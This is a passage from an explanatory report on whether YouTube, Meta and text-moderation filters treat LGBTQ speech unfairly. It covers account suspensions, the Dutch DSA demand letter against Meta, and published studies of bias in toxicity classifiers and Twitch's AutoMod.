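Howell also said that their language had been called "horrific and inappropriate", so strong language is another possible cause. YouTube's advertising rules restrict some strong language and adult themes, but do not list the word "gay" as making a video ineligible. If an episode of a comedy podcast contains both "gay" and a lot of swearing, we can't tell from its loss of ads which was responsible. The couple may be right, but a sentence in an interview is much weaker evidence than the 2019 tests.

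In the same month, YouTube specified three kinds of content that can stop a whole channel from being paid. It said it was clarifying its existing rules, not changing them (Southern, 2026, *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid*). Written rules were never the main issue, though, because videos using the word "gay" consistently lost their ads in 2019 while YouTube's executives insisted that no policy required it.

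Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the title tests since 2025. The latest outside research on YouTube's advertising concerns the opposite mistake, allowing ads that should be blocked. Global Disinformation Index's *Monetising Hate* (2026) estimates that 100 channels publishing what it classifies as hate speech will earn $13.3 million in ad revenue this year. Woods (2026), in *Hate Speech Still Pays on YouTube. Regulators Should Follow the Money*, thinks the most revealing thing about that research is how little anyone outside the company can find out.

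Demonetisation has also become harder for outside researchers to detect. Dunna and colleagues inferred it from an absence of ads, but researchers can no longer do this because in November 2020 YouTube began to allow ads on videos that earn their creators nothing.

Creators can still see the status of their own videos, so Howell and Lester are in a better position than most researchers. They could upload several unlisted copies of one episode, bleeping "gay" out of some, the swearing out of others and nothing out of the rest, then repeat the uploads in a different order a week later. If the copies without "gay" were the only ones to keep their ads both times, that would be much stronger evidence than anyone has published since 2019.

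## Were LGBTQ accounts singled out on Instagram and Facebook?

Since late 2025, LGBTQ bars, magazines, artists and community groups in several countries have complained that Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook, suspended their accounts without a proper explanation. Meta has admitted some mistakes but denies singling anyone out. The suspensions are well documented, but nobody outside Meta has shown that LGBTQ accounts fared worse than comparable ones, although there are reasons to suspect it. A YouTuber who loses advertising can test the decision by uploading the same video again with one word changed, but someone whose whole account is suspended can't run a similar test.

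### Hidden hashtags and looser speech rules

In January 2025 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported that Instagram was hiding hashtags such as #gay, #lesbian and #trans from teenagers because it treated them as sensitive content. Meta called the restriction an error and reversed it. As with TikTok's hashtag blocks, anyone with a teen account could check the claim by repeating the search.

The same month, Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech. It now lets users call LGBTQ people "mentally ill" or "abnormal" (Maxwell, 2026, *Meta Suspends Another Queer SF Venue’s Accounts Amid Growing Censorship Concerns*). Meta said the new rules were meant to allow more speech and reduce mistakes. It also said it would aim its automated tools mainly at serious violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud, and would usually wait for a user's report before acting on less serious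 ones.

The new rules allowed more insults against LGBTQ users but did not forbid anything that LGBTQ users post, so they cannot by themselves explain why a gay bar would lose its account.

According to Maxwell, GLAAD's 2026 Social Media Safety Index concludes that Meta's platforms still pose significant risks to LGBTQ users, and cites both the suppression of their accounts and weak protection against hate. But the index scores companies' written policies, not their enforcement, so a low score is poor evidence of how many accounts Meta wrongly suspended.

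### The removals of late 2025 and spring 2026

In December 2025, more than 50 organisations working on LGBTQ rights, abortion access and reproductive health accused Meta of removing or restricting accounts on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. In *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions*, Wells (2026) quotes campaigners calling the removals and restrictions "one of the biggest waves of censorship" on Meta's platforms. In Australia, sex workers and pole-dancing businesses were among those who complained that month.

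A larger wave followed in April 2026. Repro Uncensored (2026), a nonprofit that tracks online censorship, said it had documented more than 130 reports of censored accounts that month, most of them on Instagram in the European Union. News coverage usually put the figure at more than 100 LGBTQ and sexual-health accounts.

The reasons Meta gave often had no obvious connection to the accounts. On 29 April it suspended BUTT, a long-running magazine about queer culture, for "account integrity" violations. GCN's *Meta faces backlash over increased censorship of LGBTQ+ content* (2026) explains that such violations involve authenticity or misleading identity. A month earlier, Meta had disabled the artist Stuart Sandford's accounts for "fraud and deception", according to Repro Uncensored's list of cases.

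The best-known account in the April wave belonged to Bellesa Boutique, a sex toy retailer with more than 700,000 followers. Meta said the shop had broken its rules on sexual solicitation more than three times. Wells reports in *Instagram suspended more than 100 LGBTQ+ and sexual health accounts in April* that Bellesa's chief executive, Michelle Shnaidman, replied that Meta had given no clear examples before it disabled the account, and that Bellesa later alleged the offence was using the word "clitoris". Many of Bellesa's followers were LGBTQ, but many were not, and a dispute over a sex toy shop is weak evidence of how Meta treats gay people.

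In May, Meta suspended at least five prominent queer accounts in Brazil, including that of the news site GayBlogBR. The accounts had more than 1.7 million followers between them. Wells reports that several came back after the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo contacted Meta.

The Oversight Board had already ruled that Instagram was wrong to remove another Brazilian account's post celebrating lesbian visibility. The finding rests on more than the owner's word, but it concerns only one post, so it does not show how often Instagram makes that mistake.

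### Bars and clubs

From July to November 2026, the complaints came mainly from nightlife. The Australian cases in the table come from Gay Express' *Sydney and Melbourne Queer Venues Hit by Wave of Meta Suspensions*, and those in Los Angeles from Wells. In San Francisco, Metro Weekly covered the Stud, the city's oldest gay bar, and Barmann's *Castro Nightclub Beaux Calls on Meta to Stop Shutting Down Its Instagram* (2026) covered Beaux. The two Florida cases come from The Advocate's *Why does Meta keep suspending the Instagram accounts of gay bars?* (2026) and Instinct Magazine's *Instagram Strikes Again* (2026).

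| Venue | When Meta acted | Ground it gave | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Laird, Melbourne | By July | Human exploitation | Facebook page, after seven appeals. Instagram account deactivated |
| UBQ, Melbourne | July | Review for "drugs and guns" | Facebook page still restricted at the time of the report |
| Palms on Oxford and Tribe @ 231, Sydney | July | Community standards, no rule named | Owner still locked out at the time of the report |
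| The Stud, San Francisco | July | Human trafficking | Instagram account, on 25 July, after a rejected appeal |
| Beaux, San Francisco | 15 September | None | Newest account, the next day. Two older ones still gone |
| Club Cobra and Club Chico, Los Angeles | 1 January and May | None | Instagram accounts, in mid-September |
| Anthem, Orlando | 20 October | Community standards, no rule named | Still gone on 23 October |
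| Savoy, Orlando | 20 October | Human exploitation | Accounts restored by 31 October |

Savoy's case is the clearest failure. When the bar appealed, Instagram replied that it had made a mistake and that its review had found no violation. It then sent another notice saying it had permanently deleted the account. Since Instagram had just cleared the bar, the deletion notice can be explained without bias against queer content. The most likely cause is a fault in the appeals process, though Meta has not confirmed this.

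In Sydney, Michael Lewis, who runs Palms and Tribe, received an email inviting him to appeal, but to do so he had to log in to the account Meta had locked. He tried about 20 times before he was told to wait 24 hours.

Press attention worked better for Club Cobra and Club Chico, which got their pages back after the Los Angeles Times contacted Meta. Meta did not tell the newspaper why it had suspended them. Catch One, founded as the city's first nightclub for Black lesbians, regained its Facebook page after a state politician intervened. *After outcry, Meta reverses suspension of SoMa queer bar's Instagram page* (Pho, 2026) reports that San Francisco lawmakers had criticised the Stud's suspension before Meta reversed it.

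When Meta restores an account after a journalist calls, it may have reviewed the case properly for the first time and found an error, or it may have wanted to avoid bad publicity. Either way, a bar without press contacts is less likely to get its account back. Meta restored a Beaux account that had about 2,000 followers, but not the original, which had more than 24,000.

Catch One's owner, Mitch Edelson, estimated that ticket sales fell by up to 80% while the club could not promote itself on Facebook and Instagram as usual. Some owners paid Meta for a verification subscription, hoping to reach a person. Others turn to scammers, who charge up to $3,000 to recover an account and may then extort more by threatening to have it removed again, according to Digital Rights Watch's *Amid Repro Uncensored and Dutch queer groups’ landmark legal action against Meta* (2026).

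The suspensions continued into late November. Assigned Media's *Meta has a Censorship Problem* cites Repro Uncensored as reporting more than 50 suspended LGBTQ accounts in one week. By then, GLAAD, Repro Uncensored and the campaign group All Out had started a petition. The Advocate's *GLAAD launches campaign urging Meta to stop censoring LGBTQ+ accounts* (2026) quotes a GLAAD spokesperson as saying that restoring accounts afterwards was not an adequate solution.

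### Meta's defence and Repro Uncensored's count

Meta mainly responds that everyone is subject to the same rules, and that claims of enforcement "based on group affiliation or advocacy are baseless". The Advocate's *Instagram censorship crackdown sparks alarm among LGBTQ+ creators* reports that the company also acknowledged suspending some accounts in error before quickly reinstating them.

The statement denies disparate treatment, and nothing comparable to TikTok's leaked rules for Turkey has emerged from Meta to contradict it. But it does not address disparate impact, and a rule about sexual imagery could easily affect gay clubs more than many other businesses.

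Meta also disputed the list of 51 accounts that Repro Uncensored had named in a widely shared Instagram post, saying that most were active again and three did not exist. The first point is compatible with the complaint, because an account that is active in May may have been gone for two weeks in April. The three names may have been misspelt or out of date, and such errors suggest that nobody checked every entry carefully, but the list still includes 48 other accounts.

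Repro Uncensored gathers its cases mainly through an online form. It counts each account on each platform separately, so three accounts banned on Instagram, Facebook and Threads make nine cases. Because Meta often suspends linked accounts together, one mistaken flag can add several cases to the total. For example, if a manager has a personal profile and runs pages for three bars, all on both Instagram and Facebook, a flag on the profile could take down every account and add eight cases.

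Meta seems to have repeatedly taken down connected accounts together. Fran Soza Martínez, a journalist in Berlin, lost the Instagram accounts of a podcast and an equipment rental service for queer and trans artists after Meta took down the Facebook account they were linked to, according to *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). In Los Angeles, Meta suspended about a dozen staff members and promoters connected with Club Cobra and Club Chico. These losses were real for the people affected, but they may have resulted from far fewer separate decisions than the number of accounts suggests.

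The figures also cover more than LGBTQ accounts, since Repro Uncensored records the removal of abortion advice, sex education and political activism. Its published cases include a Mexican account about disappeared people and around 100 attacks on Albanian activists and news organisations. Headlines have sometimes dropped these distinctions. Lavender Magazine's *Meta Suspends Dozens Of Dutch LGBTQIA+ Accounts For Second Time* (2026) cites an NL Times estimate of only five to ten Dutch accounts.

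Repro Uncensored helps people recover their accounts, which gives victims a good reason to contact it, and it is also taking action against Meta. Neither fact makes its cases false. Its records show that the problem is widespread and recurs in clusters. They cannot show that LGBTQ users lose accounts more often, because they don't include the number of comparable accounts that Meta left alone or suspended by mistake. A bakery owner who lost an Instagram account, for example, would probably never think to report it to Repro Uncensored.

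### Possible causes

Meta may have been suspending all kinds of accounts by mistake. In mid-2025 the BBC reported that Instagram had banned users after wrongly accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, and these were not mainly LGBTQ users. Thomas Gericke, a business consultant who advertised on Instagram, told Ströbele Romero that Meta's AI bans people for the wildest reasons. In October 2026 Meta suspended the account of No Kings, an American protest movement against Donald Trump, and then apologised.

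Meta announced in March 2026 that AI systems would make such decisions, with people playing a central role only in the most critical ones, such as appeals against account closures. That might have made things worse, but it cannot explain the removals of December 2025, which came earlier.

The April wave also coincided with a purge in which almost every account lost followers, according to Gay Express' *Hundreds of LGBTQ+ and Sexual Health Instagram Accounts Reportedly Suspended*. If Meta was removing fake accounts, that would fit the "account integrity" notice sent to BUTT. This explanation would be much stronger if straight bars and other small businesses had lost accounts at the same rate in the same weeks.

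Rules on sexual content may explain the suspensions. Gay nightlife venues often advertise with revealing photos, and the last posts on Beaux's account before its suspension were mostly photographs of shirtless men, men dancing together and flyers for parties. San Francisco's Leather and LGBTQ Cultural District lost its account for a few days after posting a picture of two shirtless people in puppy masks, which Instagram removed because it "may show sexual activity". Bellesa and several sex educators who were not specifically LGBTQ also lost their accounts, which suggests that sexual content was the trigger.

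This could even explain some of the trafficking notices. A flyer with a half-dressed dancer, a price and an address resembles an advertisement for sexual services, and a classifier might confuse the two. But that is a guess, and it does not explain why Meta reviewed UBQ for drugs and guns.

In July a Virginia man who runs a Facebook page called Gay Pride shared an advertisement he had just seen on Facebook for PrEP, a drug that prevents HIV infection. The advertisement showed muscular men in Speedos. Maxwell reports that Facebook removed his post under its rules on nudity and sexual activity and suspended the page. Facebook had therefore allowed the picture as an advertisement but not as a post. It may check paid advertisements differently from ordinary posts, though, so the inconsistency may have nothing to do with the page being gay.

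If sexual imagery alone explains which accounts are penalized, gay choirs and bookshops should be about as likely to be penalized as other choirs and bookshops, and straight strip clubs should be as likely to be penalized as Beaux. A researcher could check both predictions using public lists of venues. Whether Meta's systems classify the same amount of bare skin as more sexual on a gay man or a trans woman is a separate question about images.

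**False reports.** Honey Mahogany, a co-owner of the Stud, said someone had been flagging its trans parties as human trafficking. Another co-owner, Albee, said harassers report drag venues "for fun" until a platform acts. The offending post was more than a year old, which is consistent with either a hostile person searching the archive or software rescanning old posts. Index on Censorship describes a cabaret performer who tells her audience that many of the cast are "systematically reported".

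Account holders cannot see who reported them, so those who believe a coordinated campaign targeted them are usually inferring it. Organised abuse of Meta's reporting tools does happen. In the CIVICUS Lens interview *Fundamental rights are not optional for technology companies* (2026), Repro Uncensored's director, Martha Dimitratou, described a person in Albania who filed copyright complaints and admitted being paid to target several accounts, but that case concerned activists and journalists in a political dispute. All Out's November petition, *Hey Meta*, blames coordinated mass reporting by anti-LGBTQ groups but gives no evidence of a particular campaign.

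Meta could quickly use its own logs to settle whether a campaign of false reports caused the suspensions. A burst of reports from connected accounts just before a suspension would point to a campaign. If most suspended venues had received no unusual reports, a campaign would not explain their suspensions. Meta would bear some responsibility even if a campaign had succeeded, because a false report harms a venue only if the person or software checking it wrongly upholds it.

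Barmann wonders whether Meta's screening became more conservative under the new Trump administration. The timing fits loosely, since most of the documented suspensions came after January 2025, but the first large wave came almost a year later, and there were cases before the administration began. San Francisco's Trans March, for example, lost its account after its 2024 event and regained it when someone with a connection at Meta stepped in.

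Meta's January 2025 announcement may also help explain the puzzling notices. Meta said it would keep using automation for grave offences, and many of the notices cite such offences, including human exploitation, drugs and fraud. An automated system that searches aggressively for traffickers will wrongly flag some innocent people. Testing this explanation would require Meta's monthly rates of mistaken suspension for LGBTQ and other accounts from 2024 onwards. A rise for both groups would suggest a general change in enforcement, while a rise for LGBTQ accounts alone would be much stronger evidence that they were singled out.

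Meta's software may react more strongly to queer words or people than to others. Mitchell, who manages UBQ's social media, said the only apparent connection between its flagged posts was the phrase "Be here, be Queer". But the posts were also all weekly advertisements for events at the same venue. Mitchell could have learned more by posting two versions of one flyer, with and without the phrase, from separate accounts, though few people whose business depends on Instagram would take that risk.

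Lewis was suspicious because Meta locked him out a day after his two Sydney venues began promoting themselves as "100% gay-owned and operated". The venues had also just linked their profiles, and Meta tends to suspend linked accounts together. That would explain why both profiles disappeared within an hour of each other, but not what triggered the first suspension.

Many of these causes could operate at once. For example, a hostile stranger could report a party photograph, a classifier trained on advertisements for sex work could give it a high score, and the system could then suspend every account the manager runs. Mistaken enforcement of rules about sex seems to explain the most venue cases, because so many of the venues had posted suggestive pictures. General error looks more likely for a magazine accused of false identity, but bias could have contributed in both kinds of case.

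### The Dutch demand letter

On 20 May 2026 the law firm Bureau Brandeis sent Meta a formal demand on behalf of Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, Repro Uncensored and a group of affected organisations. They included BUTT, the gay rights organisation COC Nederland and Club Church, an Amsterdam nightclub that had lost and regained its Instagram account three times. Bits of Freedom's *Letter to Meta* (2026) sets out the demands:

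- Meta may block an account only for a very good reason, and only after a person has established that its content breaks the rules.
- Meta must tell each organisation which rule it broke, and whether a person or a machine made the decision.
- Meta must name a contact person, so that users do not have to rely on automated systems.

The letter relies mainly on the DSA, the European law on platforms' duties. Article 17 requires platforms to give clear and specific reasons for moderation decisions. The platform must identify the rule and the facts it relied on, explain why the content breaks the rule, and say whether it used automated means. Under Article 20, users must have at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone. If the complaint fails, the user can go to an independent dispute settlement body or to court.

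The demand for reasons has the strongest legal basis. Meta told Ströbele Romero that it gives reasons in line with the DSA, but she found that it often says only that a user broke "a" rule. If Meta sends a club only the words "human exploitation" and does not identify the post at fault, that hardly seems like an explanation. The DSA also supports the third demand, because it requires platforms to offer a point of contact that does not rely only on automated tools, though this need not be a named person.

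Requiring a person to approve every suspension beforehand goes further than the DSA, which allows software to make the first decision and requires human involvement only when the user complains. The coalition also cites the GDPR, the European data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect individuals. That argument is easier to make for an artist than for a nightclub, because the GDPR does not protect companies.

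The appeals process may be the weakest part of Meta's position. When Soza Martínez clicked on the link to object, he got a message saying that Meta was already examining his documents, though he had not submitted any. PRAZZLE Arts, an artists' platform run from Hamburg, also couldn't get a working appeal, and Meta permanently disabled its account after a few months. Meta did not answer when Ströbele Romero asked whether a human always checks an appeal.

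The coalition can win on these points without proving discrimination. Suspending an account without giving reasons breaks Article 17, whoever owns the account. The letter also alleges discrimination under Dutch law, and Bureau Brandeis calls this the first use of the DSA against discriminatory moderation by a very large platform. To support the discrimination claim, the coalition would need some comparison with accounts that are not LGBTQ.

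Bits of Freedom has beaten Meta before. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had broken the DSA by failing to preserve users' choice of a chronological feed (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). The appeal court ruled against Meta in March 2026 and raised the potential penalty from five to ten million euros, according to *What's beyond the ban?*, an article by the Amsterdam technology institute Waag Futurelab. The judgment is encouraging for the coalition because it shows that a private group can enforce the DSA in a Dutch court. The facts in that case were much simpler, though, because anyone could open the app and see that it had switched back to the other feed.

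Most of the Dutch accounts had returned by September, according to Waag Futurelab. Caspar Pisters, who handles communications for Club Church and two related venues, said getting the accounts back took two to three weeks and press involvement. He still does not know why Meta suspended them and refuses to guess, because he thinks that would mean accepting that the venues did something wrong. But the venues have become more careful about their wording.

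The coalition has described the letter as a step towards a European class action, and Digital Rights Watch and other Australian groups have said that similar cases in their country could lead to legal action. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Dutch coalition had sued Meta over the suspensions or that Meta had given it the explanations it wanted. A full answer to the second demand would cover only about a dozen organisations, but it would show which posts triggered the suspensions, whether anyone had reported them, and whether a person had reviewed them.

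## Why do text filters mistake LGBTQ speech for abuse?

Outsiders can't check whether Meta's classifiers reacted to the phrase "Be here, be Queer" in posts by UBQ, the Melbourne venue. But researchers have tested filters that other companies sell, and one that Twitch offers its streamers, by sending them text and recording the result. In a 2024 test, all five commercial filters gave sentences higher abuse scores, on average, if they contained words for LGBTQ people rather than "straight". The filters also missed a lot of real abuse, because abusers don't always use the words the filters were trained to detect.

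### How "gay" becomes a warning sign

A text classifier learns from examples that people have already labelled as abusive or harmless. Suppose a company trains one on 10,000 comments, with these invented counts:

| Comments in the training set | Abusive | Harmless | Share abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containing "gay" | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Containing "straight" | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| All comments | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |

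Most of the comments containing "gay" used the word as an insult. Gay people writing about everyday subjects had little reason to use it.

The classifier then scores the sentence "I am gay". "I" and "am" are about equally common in both kinds of comment, so they make no difference. "Gay" appears in 8% of the abusive comments and about 0.2% of the harmless ones, which makes it 36 times as common in abuse. The odds that any comment is abusive start at 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 36 gives 4 to 1, or a score of 0.8. "I am straight" scores 0.1. If the platform removes everything above 0.7, it removes the first sentence and keeps the second, even if every label in the training set was correct.

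Real classifiers also use how words combine, so they can learn that "I am gay" is harmless if their training data includes enough similar sentences. If it includes few, they rely mostly on the word "gay" itself.

The invented 80% is close to what real collections contain. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) searched HateXplain, a public set of labelled posts, for neutral words such as "lesbian" and "bisexual". Of the 552 sentences they used that contained such words, 76% were labelled hateful. Most companies do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is similarly skewed.

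This kind of bias is harder to spot than a word list like the one TikTok's comment filter seemed to use, because a biased filter doesn't block every comment that contains a given word.

In 2018 Lucas Dixon and colleagues published a way to measure the effect. Hartmann and colleagues describe the test set as 77,000 short sentences, half of them toxic, built from templates that put different identity words in the same slot. A tester might compare "Being gay is great" with "Being straight is great", a paired test like the one with YouTube titles.

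The test has limits. "Straight" also describes roads and hair, so it is not a perfect counterpart to "gay", and few people write sentences this bare. The gap in scores can also be too small to change a decision. In one example, "Being LGBTQIA+ is fun" averaged 0.31 across the commercial filters and "Being Straight is fun" averaged 0.25, and few platforms would remove either.

### Reclaimed slurs and mock insults

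Even a filter that treated "gay" and "straight" alike would still have trouble when LGBTQ people call themselves or their friends names that would be abusive from a stranger, a practice linguists call reclamation. "Queer" was once plainly a slur, but many people now use it with pride. "Dyke" is still taboo for outsiders, although lesbians hold Dyke Marches. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) add that many trans and non-binary people trade mock insults, which build solidarity and prepare them for real ones.

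Thiago Dias Oliva and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2021 by comparing tweets from drag queens and white nationalists. Perspective, a Google tool that scores comments for toxicity, rated tweets from contestants on *RuPaul's Drag Race*, an American television contest, as more toxic than tweets from white nationalists, as Dorn and colleagues recount.

The result makes some sense because toxicity is not the same as hatred. Dixon and colleagues defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. A drag queen who greets a friend with "hey, bitch" has used a rude word, but a white nationalist can calmly explain which races should leave the country without using one. Perspective may have been fairly good at spotting rude wording, but a platform that removed posts on that basis would take down the drag queen's greeting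 and leave the white nationalist's post up.

The comparison also can't give an error rate. Drag queens and white nationalists differ in what they write about and how much they swear, and someone would have to judge each tweet in context to know which scores were mistakes.

Dorn and colleagues made 109 templates by removing the slur from tweets whose authors listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, then inserted eight different slurs in turn. Six trans and non-binary annotators, working in pairs, judged whether each version would be harmful if its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and whether it would be harmful if the author did not. They labelled 15.5% of the posts harmful from an insider and 82.4% from an outsider. The wording was identical in both cases, so a filter that uses only the text cannot distinguish between them.

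The researchers then asked language models to score the posts, first from the text alone and then after telling the models whether the author was an insider and giving them four worked examples with explanations. The percentages in the first column below are approximate calculations from the published results.

| Model | Information given | Harmless insider posts flagged | Harmful insider posts missed | Harmful outsider posts missed |
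|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text only | about 80% | 3% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 | Author's group and examples | about 37% | 10% | 47% |
| LLaMA 2 | Text only | about 70% | 10% | 46% |
| LLaMA 2 | Author's group and examples | about 21% | 22% | 19% |

With the extra information, both models wrongly flagged far fewer harmless posts but missed more of the harmful posts by insiders. GPT-3.5 also missed more abuse from outsiders than it had without the information. Telling it the author's group without giving it examples worked better for abuse from outsiders, cutting the share it missed to 20%. A third model, Mistral, benefited much less from the extra information.

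Error rates on trans users' ordinary posts would be far lower than these, because the researchers tested only tweets that contained a slur and that Detoxify, a free toxicity classifier, had already rated as highly toxic. The models date from 2022 and 2023, and companies have released much stronger ones since.

Dorn and colleagues also looked at 464 posts whose wording showed that the author was an insider, such as one that used a slur for a group and then referred to "some of us". They conclude that the models did even worse on these posts because, for every model, at most 19% of the flagged posts were harmful. That conclusion is doubtful because the published figures fit a total of only about 15 harmful posts among the 464. When so few posts are harmful, most of the flagged ones will be harmless even if the filter is fairly good. If that count is right, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged around 60%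 of the harmless posts in this group, which is a high rate but lower than its 80% overall.

The choice of slur affected the models' scores much more than the annotators' judgments. It explained at most 5% of the variation in the judgments, but at least 19% of the variation in the scores when the models were given only the text. The models had apparently learned a ranking of bad words and gave too little weight to the rest of the sentence.

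A platform would have to learn authors' identities before it could use them. A register of trans users would endanger people who are not out, and an abuser could falsely claim to belong to the group. Reading the rest of the post for clues avoids both problems, but these models were poor at it.

### Five filters that platforms can buy

A website that can't build its own filter can use another company's. The site submits a comment, receives scores for categories such as insult or hate, and decides how to act on them. Hartmann and colleagues tested services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Perspective, with more than five million queries between March and August 2024. Perspective, whose customers include The New York Times, handled 500 million requests a day in 2021. The results don't directly describe TikTok or Instagram, which have their own systems.

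The researchers repeated the word-swapping test with 13,626 pairs of sentences about LGBTQ people. Bias against LGBTQ people was stronger than against any other group they could measure reliably, and it appeared in every service. The word "gay" raised the score most, by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ label. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased across all groups.

The researchers also hid words one at a time to estimate how much each contributed to a wrong decision. For every service, in at least one collection of posts, the five words that contributed most to harmless posts being flagged included "gay", "queer" or "homosexuality".

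Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 wrongly flagged posts about various minorities. For four of the services, 15% to 27% of the sample were neutral statements, seemingly flagged because they named a group. For Perspective, the share was 6%. Another 6% to 9% were counter-speech, posts that answer or quote abuse to oppose it. If Sam, the invented creator with the surgery video, repeated a stranger's insult to explain why it hurt, his reply would contain the words that made the original abusive.

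The readers also judged 2% to 13% of the posts labeled harmless to be hateful. The filter had correctly classified posts that were mislabeled in the test collection, so the measured error rates are somewhat uncertain.

Evidence is mixed on whether filters are less accurate on LGBTQ posts than on posts about other groups. Hartmann and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a service gives a random hateful post a higher score than a random harmless one, so 50% is no better than chance. On Civil Comments, a collection of fairly long comments written by people, Amazon, OpenAI and Perspective were all less accurate on LGBTQ posts than on posts about any of the seven other groups, at 85%, 72% and 86% respectively. On HateXplain, Amazon, OpenAI and Google were most accurate on LGBTQ posts. On ToxiGen, a set of subtle, mostly machine-written statements, Microsoft's service was 49% accurate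 on LGBTQ posts and OpenAI's was 86% accurate. A platform would need to test a filter on its own users' posts to know which of these results applied.

### Removing less, or missing more

Raising the threshold for removal spares more harmless LGBTQ posts but lets through more abuse aimed at the same people.

The table shows how the five services performed on Civil Comments, for all groups combined. The last two columns show the results for a hypothetical LGBTQ forum that receives 10,000 comments, 100 of them abusive, if the error rates were the same.

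| Service | Harmless comments flagged | Abusive comments missed | Harmless comments lost on the forum | Abuse left on the forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 743 | 8 |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 5,782 | 2 |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 2,020 | 28 |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 1,693 | 26 |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 327 | 21 |

Google's service would catch nearly all the abuse but remove more than half of the harmless conversation. Perspective would leave up most of the harmless conversation, but also a fifth of the abuse. Even Amazon's service, which has the best balance, would remove about eight harmless comments for every abusive one, because harmless comments are so much more common. Sending flagged comments to a moderator instead of deleting them would help, though Hartmann and colleagues warn that moderators tend to trust the software too much.

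Filters sometimes make mistakes because their threshold is badly set. On ToxiGen, Perspective scored hateful statements higher than harmless ones 83% of the time, but it missed 75% of the hateful statements because their scores fell below the threshold. It flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements, so there was room to lower the threshold, which would have caught many of the hateful statements it missed.

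Changing the removal threshold can't help when a filter scores harmless posts higher than abusive ones. Suppose a classifier gives "I am gay" a score of 0.8 and gives 0.3 to a comment that "people like that" should be kept away from schools. Any threshold low enough to remove the comment would also remove "I am gay" and almost everything else gay people say about themselves.

Hartmann and colleagues examined hateful posts that the filters missed and found that many insulted a group by implication or referred to it indirectly. Pleasant words such as "lucky" and "health" also helped lower the scores the filters gave these posts.

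### Twitch's chat filter

Twitch gives streamers a filter called AutoMod, which holds suspicious chat messages until the streamer or a moderator approves them. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) set up private streams and sent more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets. They ran the tests in December 2024 and January 2025, mostly with the discrimination filters at their strictest setting.

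AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages and wrongly stopped 16% of the harmless ones. Its filter for sexuality and gender caught 17.5% of the hateful messages it was meant to catch. Twitch may have stopped more than that, because it also blocks some messages before they reach AutoMod, apparently with a list of slurs. The paper reports 54.8% for this earlier blocking in the sexuality and gender tests. Twitch stopped more than half of the hateful messages if that is a share of all of them, but the total stays at 17.5% if it is a share of the ones Twitch caught.

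Shukla and colleagues took 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed and replaced the targeted group's ordinary name with a slur. AutoMod then stopped every one, which showed how much it depends on slurs.

AutoMod, Twitch's chat filter, could also block harmless messages for a similar reason. Twitch's rules allow sensitive words when someone clearly uses them in an empowering way. The researchers picked 20 sensitive phrases and had a language model put them into supportive or educational sentences, one of which said that all LGBTQ people should live freely. With the filters on a middle setting, AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences. That figure is not an error rate for LGBTQ speech, because other sentences concerned terrorism or reclaimed the word "bitches", and the researchers had chosen phrases likely to cause trouble.

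Raising AutoMod from the middle setting to the maximum increased the share of these harmless sentences it blocked from 89.5% to 98.5%. On a separate collection of veiled hate, the same change increased the share it caught only from 6.3% to 6.4%. A streamer who chose the maximum to protect a queer audience would have blocked more of that audience's own messages and almost no more veiled abuse.

The tests also suggest that disguising words, as TikTok users do with "le$bean", can help creators get past filters. AutoMod stopped every message containing one of 50 sensitive phrases spelt normally, but only 42% when the researchers misspelt the phrase so that it sounded the same, and 4% when they replaced some letters with asterisks. Abusers can use the same trick, though AutoMod recognised most disguised versions of a few very common slurs.

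### Better data and more context

The most direct remedy for a skewed training set is to add harmless examples. If the company in the invented example added 300 harmless comments containing "gay", the abusive share of comments containing that word would fall from 80% to 20%, and so would the score for "I am gay". However, someone would have to find and label those comments. In a classifier this simple, the score for "that's so gay" would also fall just as far, so the platform would miss more taunts unless the software could also learn from the surrounding words.

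Researchers have known about this problem for years. Dixon and colleagues described ways to measure and reduce the bias, and later projects have tried to reduce errors on reclaimed words. Hartmann and colleagues were therefore surprised to find the bias in products on sale in 2024. Most companies publish too little about their training to show whether they tried to correct it and failed, or never tried. Dorn and colleagues suggest adding more posts by marginalised people to the training data, which might teach a filter how insiders use slurs and how often people use "gay" innocently.

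Context from the conversation could help too, but some filters don't use it. Shukla and colleagues sent AutoMod 100 hateful messages, and it blocked 35. When they mixed those messages with 100 harmless ones, it blocked the same 35. A filter that evaluates each message alone cannot tell whether "shut up, you old queen" came from a joking friend or a stranger.

Language models are better suited to reading context, and companies can give them a platform's rules in plain words. When Shukla and colleagues gave Twitch's guidelines to seven language models, the models did better overall than AutoMod at telling hateful messages from harmless ones. But language models generally need more computing power than a small classifier, which matters in a live chat where messages must appear almost at once. A better overall result also doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes about queer users, as GPT-3.5 and LLaMA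 2's trouble with reclaimed slurs shows.

Another approach is to let users supply the context, since they know which of their friends are joking. In *Take the Power Back*, Luther, Heuer and colleagues (2026) asked 40 activists in Germany who had experienced hate speech what personal filters they wanted on Instagram. The activists wanted to see what a filter had hidden and to reverse its decisions. Such tools put more work on the people under attack, and they affect only what the user sees, so they can't restore a post that the platform has wrongly removed.

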